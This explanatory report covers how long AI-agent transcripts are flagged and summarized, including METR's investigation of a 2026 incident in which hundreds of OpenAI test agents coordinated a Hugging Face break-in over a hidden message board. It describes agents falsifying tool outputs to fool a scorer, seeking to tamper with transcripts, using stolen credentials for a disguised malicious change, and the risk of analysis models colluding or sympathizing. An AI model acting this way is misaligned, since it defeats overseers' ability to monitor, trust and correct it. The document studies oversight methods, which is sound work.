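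A revised version of the paper repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.2 writing the constraints and judging the runs. The log raised accuracy in identifying the type of failure by 6 to 9 points on Flash and τ-bench but lowered it by 1 to 2 points on Magentic-One. The pattern was similar with GPT-5. With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, the log alone lowered step accuracy on τ-bench from 29.1 to 27.4 percent, but the log and checklist together raised it to 34.2 percent.

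Newer models have not made the violation log redundant on these runs. Raj and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 diagnose 29 τ-bench runs from the benchmark without it. In a single attempt, GPT-5.5 found the critical step in 31 percent of the runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 41 percent. GPT-5 with the log did better, but the prompts and the way the judges read the runs also differed.

### Flags against reading load

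AgentRx gives the judge everything, which is possible only because its runs are short. On a very long run, a pipeline may have to pass on the flagged steps and leave out the rest. Suppose a run has 10,000 steps of 1,000 tokens each, and 20 of them matter. These invented figures show what stricter and looser rules might achieve:

| Steps flagged | Important steps caught | Recall | Precision | Tokens to read |
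|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9 | 45% | 15% | 60,000 |
| 300 | 15 | 75% | 5% | 300,000 |
| 1,500 | 18 | 90% | 1.2% | 1.5 million |
| 10,000 | 20 | 100% | 0.2% | 10 million |

The 5 percent precision is tolerable because flagging 300 steps reduces the reading by 97 percent, and a model needs fairly little compute to dismiss the 285 harmless ones. The low recall is more serious because a summary written from the flagged steps alone can't mention the other five important ones, however good the summarizing model is. Recall is lower still for errors that show only when two steps are compared. If both steps are among the 20 important ones, the chance that the rules flagged both is only about 55 percent.

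Loosening the rules brings diminishing returns. Going from 60 flags to 300 adds one important step for every 40 extra steps read, while going from 300 to 1,500 adds one for every 400. Reading unflagged steps at random is even less efficient. A reviewer who picked 300 of the remaining 9,700 steps would have about a 15 percent chance of finding any of the five important ones among them. A random sample is still useful for checking the rules, because the table can be filled in only for runs whose important steps are already known.

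Raj and colleagues measured a similar trade-off when they looked for faulty benchmark tasks behind 50 failed runs. A specialized auditing tool had 83 percent recall and 51 percent precision, while their own method had 50 percent recall and 100 percent precision. Their F1 scores were almost the same, at 0.63 and 0.67, but a team that can check every alarm would prefer the auditing tool, because checking alarms can't recover the faulty tasks a method missed.

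### Errors that leave nothing to flag

Many rules look for signs of failure, so they can miss a wrong action that succeeds. In one τ-bench run, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose and the agent cancelled the whole order. The call was valid, and the tool carried it out. The cancellation check described above could also pass, because it compares the order number and looks for the customer's consent, and both can be in place when the agent cancels too much. Catching this error takes a rule about the shop's policy, which doesn't allow customers to cancel part of an order. The error in *LongRCA Bench*, where an agent recorded a nightly hotel price as a two-night total, is even harder to catch because the search result gave no unit to check against.

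Omissions are difficult to catch with rules because a guard needs a step to apply to. If an agent cancels an order without ever asking for confirmation, a rule can catch the omission at the cancellation step. But if the missing action should have come last, the rule has to apply to the end of the run, and somebody must know what the agent should have done there. In one Flash run, the final answer didn't tell the engineer to delete a leftover virtual machine through the link provided. The annotators could see this because they had the correct solution.

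AgentRx instructs its model-based checks to treat a criterion as unclear when evidence is missing, and an unclear criterion can't produce a violation. This prevents false alarms, but the checks can miss violations of a rule that requires a confirmation, because the missing evidence may itself be the violation.

In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn present a related tool, AgentPex, which extracts rules from an agent's prompts and system instructions and checks the agent's runs against them. They argue that testing only the outcome can miss unsafe tool use and other procedural failures. These rules can apply to runs that appear to have succeeded, like the database move, but they cover only what the instructions mention.

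A rule that examines one step at a time can't catch conflicts between distant steps. AgentRx's code checks can look back through the whole record, as the T-shirt check does when it fetches the earlier tool result. A similar function could catch the faulty import in the database move by comparing its row count with the one from step 38. But the model that writes the constraints would first have to connect two steps that are 74 steps apart, and it could miss the connection as easily as a summarizer could. The published model-based check would help less, because it directs the checking model to the two or three steps before the current one.

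### Flags as a filter or as annotation

A pipeline can use flags as a filter, passing only the flagged steps to the summarizer, or as annotation, passing the whole log with the flags attached. AgentRx's main results don't directly compare the two approaches, because every variant gives the judge the run.

However, the judge has to look for a later recovery to decide whether a failure was critical, and a filter that kept only flagged steps would usually remove recoveries, since they tend to be steps where things went right. A summarizer that saw only the flagged steps might therefore report problems that the agent had fixed a few steps later. Adding the steps around each flag would help with quick repairs, but including two steps on either side could turn 300 flagged steps into 1,500.

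The closest evidence on filtering comes from Zhang and colleagues' pipeline for *LongRCA Bench*. Its final model call receives the original text of nominated steps and related instructions, but also the chunk summaries and an outline of the run, so it is less strict than a pure filter. Even when the selection included the decisive step, the final call did not always identify it. A model nominated the steps, so fixed rules might do better or worse.

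Annotation keeps unflagged steps available, but the model must still read the whole log, and the Magentic-One results suggest that a long list of violations can distract the judge from the right step. If the log exceeds the context window, a single call can't process it, but a pipeline could split the log and give every chunk call the flags from the entire run. At 50 tokens each, 300 flags would add only 15,000 tokens to a chunk of 200,000. In the database move, the call that summarizes steps 101 to 150 would receive a note that a row-count test failed at step 239, with 12,466 rows instead of the expected 12,480. That would give the model a reason to keep the line "12466 rows imported".

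## METR's reading of 1,300 transcripts after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI's offices.

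AgentRx could show its judge a whole run because its runs were short. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, and a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries. OpenAI kept some of the quantities confidential, but if the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens (an invented figure), they would total 6.5 billion. One person reading full time would need about 170 years to read that much, so models did almost all of the reading.

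### Twelve questions put to every transcript

METR describes a pipeline with four stages:

1. A pattern search selected the transcripts of agents that had used the message board.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read every context window of every transcript in twelve separate sweeps, each looking for one kind of behaviour. For each window it listed the most relevant entries. Each came with an explanation, a label for the type of behaviour where one applied, and a rating from 1 to 5 with a reason for it.
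3. After each sweep, an analysis agent based on the same model read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, including some with each label. It also searched parts of the transcripts and wrote reports on how common the behaviour was, with notable examples.
4. The researchers read reports and checked selected claims against the transcripts.

An agent that works for days fills its context window many times, so each transcript consists of many windows. Using each window as a chunk presumably let the model read what the agent had in context at one time, but no single call could capture connections between windows or between agents.

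The sweeps covered subjects such as attacks on Hugging Face, helping other agents, deceiving humans and considering whether to alert them. They were closer to extraction than to summarization, because each result pointed to a particular entry in a transcript. Anthropic's two-level system summarizes an interaction once and builds its reports from that summary, whereas METR had the model reread the full record for each new question. The researchers therefore didn't have to choose all the fields in advance. They designed eight of the sweeps during their second visit and added four during the third, after learning more about what to look for.

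Repeated reading requires a lot of computing capacity. OpenAI first allowed the team 40 million tokens a minute and later raised the limit to 400 million. Twelve sweeps of the invented 6.5 billion tokens would take about 32 hours at the first limit, most of the two days that OpenAI originally planned for the visit, and a little over three hours at the higher one.

### How OpenAI chose the transcripts

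For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every transcript from the test between 7 and 13 July that contained the message board's address followed by "zz", the letters agents used to begin their messages. This search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had.

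Both searches use rules to flag whole runs. As with flags on single steps, a broader rule misses fewer relevant runs but leaves more text to read. The later rule has an advantage because an agent could hardly use the board without the board's address appearing in the transcript, whatever the agent wrote there. A search for words about the intrusion can miss an agent that contributed to an earlier stage or used different words.

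But the wording may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI says its first search also looked for the board's address with "zz". METR doesn't explain why that search returned so few transcripts. OpenAI may have required several signs at once or searched a smaller collection.

The early set contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity, and a better summarizing model could not have recovered the rest. Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" when it received the larger set. The researchers learned only then how the work was divided into projects, that one agent had coordinated much of it, and that agents had falsified some tool outputs. With the smaller set, they had not been certain that a name on the message board always belonged to the same agent.

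### Tracing messages to test completeness

The researchers could measure these gaps because the board contains each message, and the transcript of the agent that wrote it contains the action that posted it. If someone picks messages at random from the board and looks for the matching actions, the share found is an estimate of how much of the board's activity the transcripts cover.

The team and OpenAI ran this test several times, leaving out messages that were only parts of files:

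| Transcripts searched | Messages | Found in the transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| about 285 | 15 about the attack | 3 (20%) |
| about 285, searched again in more detail by OpenAI | the same 15 | 6 (40%) |
| about 285, searched by OpenAI | about 300 about the attack | 25% |
| about 1,300 | 100 on any subject | 93 traced to the exact action |

With only 15 messages, a result of three is consistent with a true share of about 4 to 48 percent. The second search also found twice as many as the first, so a failed search doesn't prove that a transcript is missing. The sample of about 300 gives a much more reliable figure. METR says the true share was probably slightly higher than 25 percent, because that search also missed some matches.

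In the final set, an analysis agent searched exhaustively for each of the 100 messages and tried other methods if the first search failed. It found the exact action for 93. It identified the likely author of six more but not the action, usually because the transcript ended too early or a reset of the agent's container (the isolated environment in which it ran) had erased part of the record. It found no author for the remaining message. METR's table lists seven messages with a likely author but no action, instead of six, so its categories add up to 101. One message may have been counted in two categories because a background script posted it after the transcript ended.

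METR concludes that agents in the final set were responsible for well over 95 percent of activity on the board, but the transcripts record only a bit over 90 percent of it. One failure in a sample of 100 rules out a share below about 95 percent with the usual confidence, so "well over" is a reasonable best estimate but not a guaranteed minimum. A separate estimate suggests that container resets erased 3 to 4 percent of what the agents did after finding the board, which fits the tracing results.

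The test gives more weight to agents that wrote more. An agent with 500 messages is 250 times as likely to appear in the sample as an agent with two, and an agent that only read the board can't appear at all. The test therefore measures the share of messages the transcripts cover, which can differ from the share of agents.

The selection and the test also depend on the same message board. An agent that communicated only through another channel would be missing from both the selected transcripts and the sample, so the result could look nearly perfect even though that agent was missed. METR searched for other channels and found several, which it believes carried a small minority of the relevant communication. But it searched only the selected transcripts, so it could still have missed agents that never used the main board.

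A reviewer could test a summary in a similar way if there were a second record of the run. In the database move, the old database might keep its own log of commands that change or delete data. The reviewer could pick ten of these commands and look for each in the summary. The summary should include the deletion of the old orders table. If it didn't, the reviewer would find an omission that they couldn't have detected from the summary alone.

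### Putting the runs on one clock

A transcript shows the order of one agent's actions, but step 112 in one run may come before or after step 40 in another. The team needed to know when actions happened to establish which agent discovered something first, or whether one could have reacted to another. The transcripts had only approximate start and end times, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the time of every action with the time and computing capacity available.

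METR therefore looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date or receiving a web response that included the time. A program checked that each time came from the relevant tool result and discarded any that were out of order or fell outside the transcript's start and end times.

Between two known times, METR assumed that each message in the transcript took equally long. If message a has the known time t(a) and message b has the known time t(b), a message k between them gets the estimate

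t(k) = t(a) + (k − a)/(b − a) · (t(b) − t(a))

Suppose message 100 came at 10:00 and message 140 at 10:20. Message 110 is a quarter of the way through, so its estimated time is 10:05. But if the agent ran a 15-minute command just after message 100, and the other 39 messages were spread over the remaining five minutes, message 110 actually came at about 10:16. The method works best where known times are close together and no single action takes very long.

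The program estimated times before the first known time and after the last by continuing the nearby trend if at least four known times fitted a straight line well. Otherwise it relied on the transcript's approximate start or end time. METR also adjusted for container resets.

METR measured the error by hiding one known time, estimating it from the others and comparing the estimate with the actual time. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, 90 percent of errors were at most about a minute, and 99.8 percent were at most five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours, but the fifth largest was only about 20 minutes.

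These figures are probably too favourable, because known times tend to cluster. A hidden time usually had another known time close by, but an action in a long stretch without known times had none nearby. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions. METR's times were right to within a few seconds for the ten actions with a known time, and to within a few minutes for the ten with interpolated times. METR still warns that estimates may be wrong by hours in stretches with few known times, or near the start or end of a run.

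An error of 12 seconds can reverse the order of two messages posted moments apart, though it hardly matters in a chart of hourly activity. In one case, three agents seemed to have used a technique before the agent that made it widely known, and METR gives inaccurate timestamps as one possible explanation. In another, an event appeared to predate the message board, so METR suspected an error in the time, the order of the transcript or the classification. Reviewers are unlikely to notice a wrong order unless it looks impossible.

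### Linking messages to the agents that acted on them

An agent that acts after another agent posts a message may never have read it, so exact times alone can't establish that the message caused the action. To trace causes across transcripts, METR had GPT-5.6 Sol pick out the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read in each context window. A message counted as read only if the agent did something significant with it. The model recorded each message's type and its meaning in context, and the pipeline then matched the writers' entries with the readers' entries.

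The messages were hard to understand without context. In an article carried by The Indian Express, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, says that the agents' code words, such as "ResetNexus" and "poisoned", often caused problems for the AI analysis. The transcript of the agent that wrote a message can show what it was supposed to mean, and the transcript of an agent that read it can show how that agent understood it.

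The fixed limits affect some messages more than others. If an agent writes 50 messages in one window, the model can list only five of them there, but the other 45 can still enter the database if the model lists them in a reader's window. Suppose the model lists a particular message in half of the windows where an agent read it. The chance that it lists the message at least once is 99.9 percent with ten independent readers and 50 percent with one. The method is therefore good at finding messages that influenced many agents, but more likely to miss an exchange between two agents.

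The database contained about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, but by another METR count, agents had posted only about 70,000 messages and files. METR estimates that roughly 2 to 10 percent of cases were double counted because matching failed, which can't account for most of the excess. It suspects that a larger part came from messages that agents tried to send but never posted, for example because they were too long. A model that reads an agent's attempt to post something may record it as posted.

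Each time an agent read a message, the model also rated from 1 to 5 how much that agent changed what it was doing. In some charts METR squared these ratings, so a 5 counted 25 times as much as a 1. The ratings rank messages by their apparent effect, which is more useful to a reviewer than the number of messages sent. But they depend on a model's judgment about why an agent changed course, and the agent might have done the same thing without the message.

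The links revealed patterns that no single transcript contained. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to the same coordinating agent, some through other agents. A summary of one of those runs might accurately report that the agent had accepted a task from another agent but give no sign that many other tasks came from the same source.

Matching can cover far more messages than the tracing test, but it can't reveal a missing transcript because it starts with the transcripts. The tracing test starts with a message on the board, so it can show that the writer's transcript is missing.

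METR also used the database to sort messages by project. An analysis agent devised 56 categories, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assigned each message to one. The researchers then grouped the categories into larger ones and merged two of these because the model could not reliably tell them apart. They did this work at the last minute and had no chance to check exactly how much of the surrounding context Terra had received.

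### What the sweeps missed

An early sweep for deception missed the falsified tool outputs, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. Cotra, one of the two METR investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the team found examples only on the second-to-last day, when it followed up on the results of a deception sweep.

The wording of the question may have contributed. During the second visit, the sweep looked specifically for attempts to deceive humans, but the agents that falsified outputs were trying to fool an automated scorer, so a model could answer the question correctly without mentioning them. Sample size may also have mattered on the first visit, when the team examined only 10 to 30 transcripts for deception. If 7.4 percent of transcripts contained falsified outputs, as the final count suggests, a random sample of 10 would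 include none 46 percent of the time, and a sample of 30 would include none 10 percent of the time.

METR then added a sweep for tampering with transcripts. The sweep and follow-up analysis identified at least 96 transcripts with falsified outputs. The model still missed several cases, including one the researchers already knew about, which involved the agent that had founded the message board. METR thinks this was mainly because the falsification was complex and took place in background processes that were hard for the model to follow. Some of the evidence may also have been in missing parts of the transcripts.

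The figure of 96 is therefore a minimum, and METR doesn't estimate the sweep's recall. A second, independent sweep would have made an estimate possible. Suppose it had found 80 transcripts, including 64 of the original 96, or two thirds. If those 80 were also two thirds of all cases, the total would be 120. But two sweeps by the same model would tend to miss the same difficult cases, so the true total would probably be higher.

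False outputs also undermine a common way of checking summaries, which is to trust a tool's output over the agent's reasoning when the two disagree. Lyu and colleagues do this when they work out what a run achieved. In these transcripts, a summary could report the output accurately and still be false. METR found only small tests that were obvious to a reader, but it can't rule out that it missed more careful falsification.

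The results also depended on how a behaviour was defined. The final sweep found that at least 20 percent of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates of about 50 percent used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. METR thinks the final sweep's interpretation of the behaviour was too narrow and that 20 percent is an underestimate. Reports of such figures should therefore include the criteria and preferably some borderline cases.

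Rare behaviours are easier to verify because people can read every result. The sweep for agents that considered alerting humans returned ten cases, of which METR counts three to six as real. That precision is low, but ten cases are quick to check. For a sweep with hundreds of results, the researchers had to rely on samples and the model's own ratings.

### More analysis than anyone could read

The investigation used about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, and the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. At an assumed 500 words a page, reading a thousand pages once would take 35 hours. If the transcripts totaled 6.5 billion tokens, an invented figure, these pages would be about one ten-thousandth as long. That was still too much for three people to read while also designing sweeps, interviewing OpenAI's researchers and writing a report.

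The team had no time to read and use much of the analysis from three sweeps, which covered large joint projects, team structures and evading security checks. For the sweep on evading security checks, the report uses examples from an earlier version with fewer transcripts. The researchers read the analysis of other hacking targets only quickly, and METR published a table of motives for 100 agents that nobody had time to inspect in detail.

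If nobody reads the page containing a finding, the finding will be missing from the final report, just as if a model had left it out of a chunk summary. This omission is easier to fix because the page may still exist, but someone has to go back and read it. Another model could condense the thousand pages, but that would add another level of omissions. METR said the analysis agents' reports often failed to highlight the most important findings, so a further summary could easily have missed them too.

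The researchers also couldn't check some claims, because OpenAI let them study the transcripts only at its offices and they wrote part of the report elsewhere. In one case, an analysis agent's account didn't make clear whether an agent had run an experiment it had agreed to, and the researchers could no longer check the transcript. A reference to the original step is useful only while the reader can open the transcript.

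A fixed set of sweeps also covers only the questions chosen in advance. Sloan argues in *Digital pantograph* that reading documents gives a person new questions as well as answers, while asking a model about them gives only answers. For example, the investigators did not examine the ends of the runs to find out why so many agents had stopped at the same time. They did ask one agent to search all the transcripts for anything interesting. Many of its claims were wrong, but it found examples of conflict between agents that the researchers considered useful.

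### Analysts that believed the agents

METR considers its analysis agents unreliable and says they had worse judgment than human researchers. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the researchers did not notice the omission for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Greenblatt adds that a single agent could read only a tiny fraction of the data and that the agents' accounts were often overconfident.

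The analysis agents were also too ready to adopt the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous". In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and described the change as harmless. The analysis agent did not clearly explain that this was malicious and deceptive. The researchers had another agent review the case, and that agent suggested the first account might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the action.

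A model can make this mistake without misquoting anything. An agent's reasoning usually contains a justification for its actions, and a summary that follows the reasoning closely will repeat that justification. Leaving out the reasoning would reduce this, but METR had agreed to investigate how the agents reasoned, so it could not leave the reasoning out of every summary. It could have asked for separate accounts of what an agent did and how the agent justified it.

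Using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis created a further difficulty because the model also made up about 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate deception by its analysis agents, but isn't confident that it would have detected any. In a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter argued that this method would fail if models were cooperating to deceive investigators. Another worried that sympathetic summaries could make misconduct look harmless to a human monitor. Others asked whether METR could have used models from other companies, which might not share the same sympathies but could still be credulous.

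METR defends its reliance on models by saying that a similar investigation without them would have been completely infeasible in the time available. It found that better prompts helped somewhat, but believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the models' errors. The team checked the most important claims by hand, and Greenblatt says it tried to make the analysis agents present their arguments and evidence clearly enough for a person to verify. METR still warns that its report contains anecdotes the researchers could not confirm because they had not read enough of the transcripts themselves.
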